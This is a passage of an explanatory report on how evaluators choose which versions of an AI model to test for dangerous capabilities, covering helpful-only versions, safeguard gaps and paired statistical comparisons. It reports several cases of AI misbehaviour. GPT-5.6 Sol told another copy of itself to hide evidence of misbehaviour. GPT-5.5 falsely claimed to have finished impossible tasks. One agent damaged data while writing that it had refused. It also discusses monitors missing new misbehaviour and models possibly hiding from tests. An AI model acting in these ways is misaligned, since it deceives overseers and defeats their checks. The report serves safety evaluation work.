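Staff often use a new model before the public does, and some models are never released. A model used only inside the company could sabotage research, delete data or get around the company's controls.

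OpenAI published some evidence on this for GPT-5.5. It had the newer model continue, from partway through, recorded coding sessions in which its staff had used GPT-5.4 or a pre-final version of GPT-5.5. A simulator replaced outside tools so the model could not affect real systems. An automated monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. About 0.01% of cases reached level 3 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and none reached level 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often overall, but nearly always at low severity.

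The monitor is less reliable for unfamiliar types of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested this by removing the description of one type at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the level-3 cases as level 3, although it rated 95% of them level 2 or higher. Because OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases at levels 3 and 4, they could have missed many serious cases of a new type. OpenAI was developing further checks for unusual cases at lower levels.

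The timing also makes this evidence less useful. Staff were already using a pre-final GPT-5.5 when OpenAI collected some of the sessions, and outsiders saw the results only at the public launch. OpenAI says the method could help it estimate misbehaviour before future large-scale internal use. If a company publishes such results only in launch reports, the public may learn nothing about models the company never launches.

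OpenAI shared incidents from internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol with METR, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected such problems and passed them on, but warned that fewer incidents in future models could mean that those models had learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether they had would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary pre-release test.

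METR's account is also limited as an independent check, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### When the earlier model is stronger

A released model is occasionally weaker than the one its developer showed first. OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reported that the preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize found that the released version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

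According to ARC Prize, OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and other products and using less computation. OpenAI had trained the preview on some of the test's public practice puzzles, so the difference in scores probably overstates the difference in general ability.

If dangerous capabilities followed the same pattern, a safety test of the preview would have overestimated the risk from the public model, so using that test to rule out a danger would have been cautious. A test of the released model alone would have underestimated what OpenAI's staff could do with the preview.

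## Versions without safeguards or tuned for a dangerous task

Developers train most released models to refuse dangerous requests. A test that uses such requests therefore measures both whether the model can help with an attack and whether it complies. An attacker who gets around the refusals or retrains the weights can use the model's abilities without being refused. To estimate what that attacker could do, evaluators often need a version of the model that no developer sells.

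### When refusals look like inability

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply and then trained further in biology scored above the experts.

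The simplest remedy is to change how refusals count. Suppose a model refuses a share f of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy a. Its score is

- (1 − f)a if refusals count as wrong,
- (1 − f)a + f if they count as right, and
- a if the evaluators leave them out.

The first two scores differ by exactly f, the share of questions the model refused. GPT-5.4 Thinking's two scores on the test of tacit laboratory knowledge, 65% and 83.8%, imply that it refused 18.8% of the questions and got about 80% of the others right. Leaving refusals out would have put its score at about the expert mark.

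Evaluators who leave refusals out of the score assume that the refused questions were no harder than the rest, which may be false if the most dangerous questions are also the most difficult. Counting refusals as correct answers is more cautious, but evaluators still learn little about a model that refuses nearly everything. If a model refuses every question, its true score could be anything from 0% to 100%.

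Some unhelpful answers don't look like refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer many questionable requests safely, often in general terms, instead of refusing. A grader could mark such an answer as wrong, and adjusting the score for refusals would not correct the error.

Evaluators can avoid these problems by testing a helpful-only version, which complies with almost every request. They can also train a version to be good at the dangerous task, to estimate what a skilled attacker could achieve with the same weights. Making either version is a form of elicitation, but if outsiders can make one too, leaving it untested also creates a coverage gap.

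### A helpful-only version can score lower

SecureBio tested GPT-5 Thinking both with its safeguards and in a helpful-only version. The scores below, from the GPT-5 system card, are averages over ten runs.

| Test | With safeguards | Helpful-only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 37.7% | −3.7 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% | −5.4 |
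| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% | −10.8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% | +0.2 |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | −1.0 |

The helpful-only version scored lower on four of the five tests. The first three differences are between four and eight times their standard errors, so variation between runs doesn't explain them. The last two are too small to distinguish from zero. The helpful-only version of OpenAI's older o3 model also scored lower on three of the four tests run on both versions.

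Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so removing them could not have helped much. OpenAI does not explain why the scores fell. The extra training may have damaged some of the model's knowledge. The system card's table dates the safeguarded version July 13 and the helpful-only version July 26, so the two may also come from different checkpoints.

The safeguarded version refused every prompt in the agent and long-form tests, so SecureBio could measure only the helpful-only version's performance on these longer tasks. The helpful-only version scored 0.825 on a long task in designing DNA for virology work, and 0.15 on automating a laboratory procedure, where the human baseline was 0.22.

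Testing only the helpful-only version would have understated GPT-5's virology score by 3.7 points, and testing only the safeguarded version would have revealed nothing about its ability as an agent. Using the higher of the two versions' scores on each test avoids both problems, although measurement error then biases the results slightly upward.

Bowen and colleagues define a version without safeguards as one that performs at least about as well as the public version on topics where neither refuses. GPT-5's helpful-only version fell short of that standard on at least three of SecureBio's tests. Developers can check for this problem by asking both versions harmless questions before relying on the helpful-only results.

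### Adler's case for task-specific versions

A helpful-only version answers dangerous questions, but nobody has trained it to answer them well. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies should also train versions specifically for dangerous abilities, such as designing new biological weapons, to find out how strong those abilities can get. Without those versions, he wrote, companies underestimate the risks.

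Adler found that OpenAI was the only leading company to have committed to testing task-specific versions. He praised the commitment, but OpenAI's public reports did not make clear that it was doing so. He proposed intermediate improvements for companies unwilling or unable to do such testing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a similar picture of seven companies in July of that year.

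| Company | Helpful-only version | Task-specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Tested | None reported |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | No tests reported | No tests reported |

A reader of Adler's post who had worked on early dangerous-capability tests in 2022 was surprised that task-specific training was still not standard practice. He recalled warning then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. This criticism is fairer when a test is used to rule out a dangerous ability than when it finds one.

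Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet at release, because users later fine-tune it and build agent software around it. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house, which might outperform the ordinary ones, and don't seem to test even those.

The objection is right that no test before release can establish the true worst case, but that isn't a reason to ignore the versions a developer could build today. Results from those versions give the developer a starting point, to which it can add a margin for later improvements. The margin matters more when people can download the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can test it again and tighten the safeguards.

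OpenAI revised its safety policy in spring 2025, after Adler's post. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, Adler thought removing a commitment was better than keeping it without following it, but he wanted OpenAI to say more clearly that it had "backed off" testing fine-tuned models. A few months later, OpenAI tested gpt-oss in the way he had called for.

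### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equally good model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they took a near-final checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model and made a helpful-only version that almost never refused requests. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

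They compared these versions with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High in both areas, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). They used a helpful-only o3 for the biology tests.

In biology, the tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge but scored lower on OpenAI's other tests. It fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had added training for that skill. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin.

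The hacking version improved slightly on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3 on every test. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried other kinds of training and ways of using several attempts, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

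The difference between the biology and hacking results helps explain when safeguard-free testing matters. Most of the biology gain came from ending refusals and from browsing. On the hacking tests, the original gpt-oss had never refused, and browsing helped the tuned model make progress only 4% of the time. The tuned model failed mainly because it managed time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and removing refusals cannot fix those problems.

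Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but did not significantly advance the frontier. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

They acknowledge several limits that could make the worst case for gpt-oss look too mild. Their training data was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, their agents used simple tools, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they also acknowledge that they did not tune the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was.

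Comparing a new model with existing ones can also miss a gradual rise in risk. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass the comparison even as the series reaches the High level. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

#### METR's review

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, which had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI said it adopted nine, but METR counted eight. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology but did not share them.

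Without those thresholds, outsiders have to judge gpt-oss by its distance from o3, and o3 may not have been far below High. According to METR, o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fell short only on the questions about faulty laboratory protocols. GPT-5.6 Sol later fell short on that test too, and OpenAI treated Sol as High. SecureBio found GPT-5 about as capable as o3, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High. That was a precaution, so it doesn't prove that o3 or the tuned gpt-oss had reached High. But a score slightly below o3's is weak evidence that the tuned gpt-oss was well below High.

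OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider someone with more resources than the attacker in the study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed one reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

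### Safeguards hide more in larger models

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much danger the safeguards of open-weight models hide. They compared five sizes of Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and five sizes of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion) with versions of the same models that no longer had working safeguards.

Their measure multiplies two quantities. One is accuracy, a, on harmless multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to weapons. The other is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complies with, which rises from c₀ to c₁ when the safeguards are gone. Removing the safeguards barely changed a, so the safety gap is approximately

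a × (c₁ − c₀).

The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the altered versions complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If altering the models raised compliance from 5% to 95% at every size, it would raise the product of compliance and accuracy by about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest.

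Most of the original models stayed below 0.05 on this measure, regardless of size. An evaluator who tested only the original models would have concluded that larger models were hardly more dangerous than small ones. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception because it complied more often even with its safeguards. The gap also widened with size in the Qwen family.

Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two families are too few to establish a general rule. The Llama models also come from three releases, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, so size may not explain the whole trend. The measure is also indirect, since a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on a dangerous request.

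Guessing also inflates scores. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would score about 0.25. If only accuracy above that level is counted, the Llama models' knowledge doubles from 30 to 60 points, a larger relative increase than the original measure shows.

Some of the altered versions also scored 10 to 30 points lower on written answers to harmless trivia questions, although their multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same. Like SecureBio's results for GPT-5, this suggests that testing a version without safeguards can understate what the original weights can do. Evaluators should therefore check the version's written answers as well as its multiple-choice scores.

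Newer models have overtaken gpt-oss and this experiment's Llama and Qwen models. The older measurements still show how safeguards can hide a growing ability, but developers can't use them to determine how large the gap is for a model released in 2026.

### Reporting results both with and without safeguards

Capability results and safeguard results measure different things, and Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should publish both. They distinguish four situations.

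| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to run as a service or publish as weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | May be safe as a restricted service, but not as published weights |
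| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

A developer that published only the second column could not distinguish the first situation from the third. The model refuses reliably in both, but publishing its weights would probably be safe in the first and dangerous in the third. With only the first column, nobody could tell whether a dangerous model was fit to run as a service.

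Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability with harmless chemistry questions, then rewrote those questions as dangerous requests to measure compliance.

| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
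| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look similar in ability, but o1's compliance looks similar to that of the two weaker models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Readers need both columns to see that o1 depended much more on its safeguards than those two models did. The cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance are arbitrary, so the example demonstrates the reasoning but does not settle whether any of these models was safe.

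Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found detailed results of both kinds only from OpenAI, for o1. Anthropic reported tests of a "low-refusal" version but did not say how often that version still refused requests. Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. Meta described some hacking tests of Llama as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. A developer could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing the refusal rate of the version it calls helpful-only.

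Detailed results could help attackers as well as the public. Bowen and colleagues suggest that a company concerned about this should at least disclose which thresholds a model crosses and give the full results to government bodies that can check them.

### How access decides which version matters

Zach Stein-Perlman, writing on the forum LessWrong, says a developer can show that an AI system is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them. The second approach requires the developer to stop attackers from misusing the model through the developer's service and from obtaining the weights. The version to test therefore depends on what an attacker can access.

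| What the attacker has | Version to test for the worst case |
|---|---|
| The ordinary product | The public version, with testers trying to get around its safeguards |
| Special access with looser safeguards | The same model with those looser safeguards |
| A service for fine-tuning the model | Versions that testers can produce through that service |
| Published or stolen weights | Helpful-only and task-specific versions |

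A model can belong in the third row even if its developer keeps the weights private. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the industry, Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data. Google's tests of the model with its original safeguards could not show what versions those customers might produce.

Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. A test of the model's underlying ability can cover both. But a test of Fable's safeguards is weak evidence of what a Mythos user could do. The risk from Mythos depends on its own safeguards and on how carefully Anthropic chooses and monitors who can use it.

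Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that the largest models are expensive to run and retrain, which limits direct modification to well-resourced groups. But one such group can share its altered version with others. Ordinary developers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for harmless work. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of open-weight models set lower capability thresholds for taking action before release than they would for a model they continue to control.

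## Why the flagship is not always the riskiest version

A developer that can't test every version might decide to test only the largest or most expensive one. On ExploitBench, this would have found the highest score for GPT-5.6, because the three models ranked in order of size. But a safety evaluation covers many kinds of risk, and the shortcut works only if the flagship ranks highest on every one. Published results include several cases where it doesn't.

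### A smaller model that did better at network attacks

OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a complete attack. The range had five scenarios, four of light difficulty and one of medium difficulty, and OpenAI ran 30 trials of each. In the normal condition the model received only a goal and a login key, and in the other it also received a rough plan of attack.

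Without the plan, gpt-5-thinking solved nothing. The mini model solved one light scenario, which involves gaining higher privileges in a small network, in 2 of 30 trials. The gap was wider with hints.

| Scenario | gpt-5-thinking, with hints | gpt-5-thinking-mini, with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Gain higher privileges in a small network | Solved infrequently | Solved consistently |
| Steal cloud credentials through a flawed web server | Solved infrequently | Solved a few times |
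| Set up remote control of an isolated machine | Not solved | Solved a few times |
| Break into an online shop's network (medium) | Not solved | Solved, for the first time by any model |

Neither model had a reported success on the fifth scenario, a chain of simple weaknesses.

The unaided result is weak evidence by itself. A model with a true success rate of 2 in 30 would fail all 30 trials about 13% of the time, so gpt-5-thinking could have been just as capable and failed by chance. OpenAI's main measure, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, makes the gap look much larger, about 65% versus zero. The hinted results are stronger evidence because the mini model did clearly better on three scenarios.

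OpenAI thinks gpt-5-thinking probably did worse than the smaller model because it typically ran for a shorter time. OpenAI used the maximum verbosity setting for all its dangerous-capability tests, so low verbosity was not the cause. The larger model may therefore have had the necessary skill but stopped too early. If so, better elicitation could have reversed the ranking. But someone using the two models as OpenAI ran them would have got more help from the smaller one.

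The reversal did not affect OpenAI's decision. The company judged the whole GPT-5 series to be below High in cybersecurity, because the scenario that mini solved unaided required little depth of skill and mini needed considerable help with the others. The two models scored about the same on capture-the-flag challenges. However, the outside hacking tests in the system card, run by the security company Pattern Labs, cover only gpt-5-thinking. That model succeeded in 49% of attempts at simulated network attacks, the kind of work mini had done better at in OpenAI's own tests.

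Later models have overtaken both. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each solved all five scenarios at least once in 16 trials.

### Older and specialised models

Rankings can also reverse when an older model has had more training for the task. On the expanded range of 15 scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, solved 12 and the newer, general-purpose GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 11. The difference was one scenario about getting past a firewall. The newest of the three models, GPT-5.5, still did best, solving 14.

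OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, not the flagship, had the highest of the three scores (5.8%) on a test of 20 problems from OpenAI's own research. That lead could come from a single problem.

Neither result shows that GPT-5.3-Codex was the more capable model overall. But an evaluator looking for the version that is best at hacking or AI research should include specialised models that people can still use, even if a newer general model costs more or scores higher on most tests.

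### Ability and behaviour

A model needs considerable skill to help someone break into well-defended software, so the strongest version usually poses the greatest risk of harms like this. Other harms depend more on how a model tends to behave. Any version that can edit files can delete the wrong ones, and even a weak model can mislead its user or comply with a request it should refuse. Developers train these tendencies separately from skill, so a version's size and price are poor predictors of them.

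Resistance to jailbreaks differed greatly within the GPT-5 family. When OpenAI added known jailbreaks to requests for help with nonviolent crime, the fast model, gpt-5-main, gave an unsafe answer 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. On prompts about violence, the rates were 5.2% and 0.1%. At launch, gpt-5-main answered most questions in ChatGPT, so its higher rates had a large effect on the usage-weighted average.

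Weak refusals can make a less capable version riskier, even for misuse that needs skill. On the crime prompts, gpt-5-main complied about 13 times as often as gpt-5-thinking. If gpt-5-main could do a task only a fifth as often as gpt-5-thinking when it complied, it would still succeed about 2.6 times as often per attempt.

Repeated attempts reduce the advantage of using the model that refuses less. If each attempt is independent, gpt-5-thinking gives at least one unsafe answer 39% of the time over 100 attempts and 92% of the time over 500. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually get past either model's refusals, so they will prefer the more capable one. But if they risk losing their account after a few attempts, they might do better with the model that refuses less. These figures reflect only the models' own training and exclude the monitors around them.

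Smaller models aren't always worse than larger ones at refusing harmful requests. On difficult biology prompts written by experts, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave unsafe answers 6.4% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 7.9%. On prompts resembling real use, the rates were 3.2% and 4.3%. Without the number of prompts, readers can't tell whether these small differences are real.

Which version is riskiest can also depend on how evaluators define the risk. OpenAI ran four GPT-5 versions without web access on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table below assume that a model declined to answer whenever it was neither right nor wrong.

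| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |

The fast model gave the most wrong answers per question asked, but the smallest model was wrong most often when it did answer. The flagship was not the worst on either measure. The first measure is more relevant for a person who asks a question and believes the reply, while the second is more relevant for software that moves on to another source when a model declines.

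A stronger model can also be safer in one respect and riskier in another. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 avoided accidental data destruction better than earlier models. But when Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave it an impossible programming task, in 29% of samples it falsely claimed to have finished. The rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deceptive actions by GPT-5.5 on its other tests of covert behaviour, so the increase may be specific to that kind of task.

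### Comparisons by size

Two studies from 2026 compare the behaviour of smaller and larger models from the same developers.

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight reasoning models on 1,052 invented scenarios that gave them opportunities to deceive people, exploit badly designed rewards, behave differently under evaluation or undermine oversight. Another AI model checked each response and its reasoning for warning signs, each weighted by how strongly it indicated the risk. A scenario counted as risky if the signs present made up more than 30% of the total weight.

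*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured damage by AI agents in simulated customer-service and IT systems, using nine models, 20 tasks and 2,128 runs. Software compared the database before and after each run and counted damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. The table gives the number of tasks on which each model did damage at least once.

| Smaller and larger model | Measure | Smaller | Larger |
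|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20 and 120 billion parameters | Risky scenarios (Kumarage and colleagues) | 58.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 and 397 billion | Risky scenarios (Kumarage and colleagues) | 35.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, and Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Damaging tasks out of 20 (Khurdi) | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3, 14 and 32 billion | Damaging tasks out of 20 (Khurdi) | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Damaging tasks out of 20 (Khurdi) | 1 | 1 |

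The smaller model did worse than the larger one in three pairs and the same in two. An evaluator who tested only the larger gpt-oss would have underestimated the family's rate of risky behaviour by 11.9 points.

The Qwen3.5 difference is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, although a direct comparison gives a p-value of about 0.04. The difference also disappears under a stricter standard that counts every scenario with at least one warning sign, which gives 45.8% for the smaller model and 46.4% for the larger one.

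A model's generation seems to matter more than its size. The older Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters behaved riskily in 72.7% of scenarios, about twice the rate of the much smaller Qwen3.5. Among the GLM models, the rate fell from 70.5% for GLM-4.7 to 14.5% for GLM-5.

Kumarage and colleagues warn that these drops don't establish that the newer models are better aligned. Newer models may instead recognise tests more often and behave well during them. Scenarios that probed models' awareness of their situation had the lowest average rate of risky behaviour, 28.9%, compared with 56.8% for those based on strategic games. This fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. If larger models also recognise tests more often, the gaps between model sizes could be smaller in real use, or even reverse. The study also used a single AI judge and scenarios with only one exchange, and left out the safeguards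 of a commercial product.

Khurdi is similarly cautious about what caused the trend. The larger models also differed in training and developer, and models in the middle of the ranking had nearly the same results. Even comparing the two Llama models does not isolate the effect of size, because they come from different releases. With only 20 tasks, a difference between 7 and 2 could also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test on separate samples, p = 0.13). Unequal numbers of runs probably do not explain the overall trend, since the most capable models generally had more chances to do damage.

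Counting damaging tasks also doesn't measure how often the damage happens. One task required an agent to stop until a committee approved a change. The larger Llama did damage in 12 of 16 runs, and each time it wrote that it had refused. A grader who read only its messages would have marked those runs as safe. Opus did damage in 5 of 32 runs and Haiku in 1 of 16, which is far too little data to rank them (p = 0.65). Khurdi makes no claim about which models have higher damage rates, partly because different providers ran them.

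### Choosing versions for each risk

Different risks can peak in different versions of a model, so testing a single version may not be enough. The invented figures below illustrate a family in which each version ranks highest on exactly one risk.

| Version | Completes a difficult network attack | Gives disallowed help under a known jailbreak | Damages data during office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | **40%** | 1% | 2% |
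| Mid-sized | 15% | 3% | **6%** |
| Small | 5% | **7%** | 4% |

An evaluator who tested only the flagship would get the hacking result right but report 1% instead of 7% for jailbreaks and 2% instead of 6% for damage. Choosing the version with the highest average across the three columns would lead to the same two errors, because the flagship also has the highest average, at 14.3%.

Evaluators should therefore choose which version to test separately for each risk. Filling in the full table requires nine tests, but testing only the riskiest version in each column requires three, the same number as testing the flagship on everything. The extra work is in finding out which version to choose. Short preliminary tests can narrow the choice, and if two versions have similar results, evaluators should test both.

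For misuse that requires skill, the best versions to test are the most capable general one and any tuned for similar work. Evaluators should let both run long enough to avoid mistaking an early stop for inability. For refusals, they need to test every version with different safety training or filters, which takes relatively little effort with automated prompts. For accidents, they should test the versions that people use as agents with permission to change things.

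Accident tests also need repetition, because one clean run of each version can't show which is safest. On the tasks where Khurdi's development models sometimes did damage, a single run would have looked clean 80% of the time on average. At the rate Opus did damage on the approval task, an evaluator would need about 18 runs for the chance of seeing no damage to fall below 5%.

OpenAI says it adapted the GPT-5.6 safeguards to each model's capability profile. But its risk categories concern dangerous abilities, so they don't show which model is most likely to delete a user's files or falsely report finishing a job.

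## Measuring the gap and correcting the estimate

Evaluators who left out a version of a model can often run it on some of the tasks they gave to a version they tested, then use the difference in performance to correct their estimate. If they can't run it, they have to use assumptions or past results to set an upper limit on the difference, and that limit is usually loose.

A hypothetical example shows how the correction works. A developer sells a standard version of its model and a Pro version that nobody has tested. The standard version scores 76 on a biology test where the capability threshold is 80. The standard error is 2, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 76 + 1.645 × 2 = 79.3. If the true score were higher than that, the test would give a result of 76 or less under 5% of the time. The developer therefore concludes that the model is below the threshold.

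### Listing the versions

A coverage inventory lists every version in use and shows which ones the evaluators tested for each risk. For the imaginary family, it might look like this:

| Version | Who can use it | Biology | Hacking | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Subscribers | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Pro | Top-tier subscribers | Not tested | Inferred from standard | Not tested |
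| Small | Everyone | Inferred from standard | Inferred from standard | Tested |
| Next model, unfinished | Staff | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

"Inferred" means the evaluators rely on a result from another version. Each inferred entry should name the version they measured and explain why its result carries over. Inferring the small version's biology result from the standard version's is reasonable if the small one scores lower on similar tests, but inferring Pro's hacking result from the standard version's needs a better argument, because Pro is probably stronger than the standard version.

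Each "tested" entry should specify the checkpoint, reasoning effort and tools, and whether the safeguards were on. Bowen and colleagues argue that results with safeguards and results without them can each be misleading on their own.

A developer can compile the list from its own records, which also show how much people use each version. Outsiders have to work from price lists and documentation, so they will miss versions that only staff use.

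OpenAI lists 15 in-house capability tests in the GPT-5.5 system card, but the text accounts for GPT-5.5 Pro on only four of them. An inventory would show whether OpenAI had run Pro on the other 11.

Evaluators rarely have time to run every missing test. They should start with those where the untested version is likely to be stronger and the tested one scored close to a threshold. In the imaginary family, they should start with Pro's biology entry.

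### Running both versions on the same tasks

The evaluators can compare Pro's average with the standard version's by running both on the same tasks. If Pro had its own set of tasks, one set might be harder than the other, which would distort the comparison.

Let x be Pro's score on a task, y the standard version's score on the same task, and d = x − y. The estimated gap is the average of d over all n tasks. The variance of that estimate is

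[Var(x) + Var(y) − 2Cov(x, y)] / n,

and its square root is the standard error. The covariance is positive if the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes the estimate more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends paired comparisons wherever they are practicable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same advice.

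Suppose the evaluators run both versions on 400 new tasks of the same kind as those in the original test.

| | Standard succeeds | Standard fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pro succeeds | 296 | 28 |
| Pro fails | 8 | 68 |

Pro solves 28 tasks that the standard version fails, and fails 8 that the standard version solves. The gap is therefore 20 tasks out of 400, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the evaluators had given each version a different set of 400 tasks, the standard error would have been 2.9 points. They would have needed about 1,500 tasks per version to reduce it to 1.5.

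Pairing does not always help this much. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared the accuracy of image models on original and altered pictures. Pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% for digital alterations but by less than 10% for the most extreme recaptured images. Pairing helps less when the two sets of results are less correlated, which could happen if Pro solves tasks very differently from the standard version.

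*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the average difference with its standard error and interval, along with the correlation between the two systems' scores. In the example, the correlation is 0.74. Results for individual tasks are also useful, because the whole gap comes from the 36 tasks where the versions disagree. The evaluators can read all 36 and check whether a faulty grader caused any of the disagreements.

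A model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so pairing alone doesn't show whether a difference would persist in new runs. If they have the budget, evaluators should run each version several times per task and average the results. They should also test both versions at about the same time and with the same grader, because scores can shift by several points between test runs, as Sol's did on GeneBench-Pro.

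Evaluators need to account for related questions when they calculate the standard error. OpenAI's test of unpublished laboratory protocols has 156 questions, three for each of 52 protocols. A model that misunderstands a protocol may well get all three questions about it wrong. If models always got all three right or all three wrong, treating the questions as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.7. Evaluators can avoid this by sampling whole protocols and averaging the scores within each one.

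If several versions are untested, evaluators can run them all on the same sample. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test for whether any of the models differ, which reduces to the paired comparison when there are two. To rule out a dangerous ability, though, evaluators need a separate upper limit for each version, and every limit has to be below the threshold. They don't need to widen the limits for multiple versions, because a version truly above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of getting a limit below it, however many others they test.

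### Choosing the tasks

The size of the gap depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats a model's score as an S-shaped function of its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so the same advantage in capability produces very different gaps:

| Standard version's score | Pro's score | Gap in points |
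|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.7% | 0.7 |
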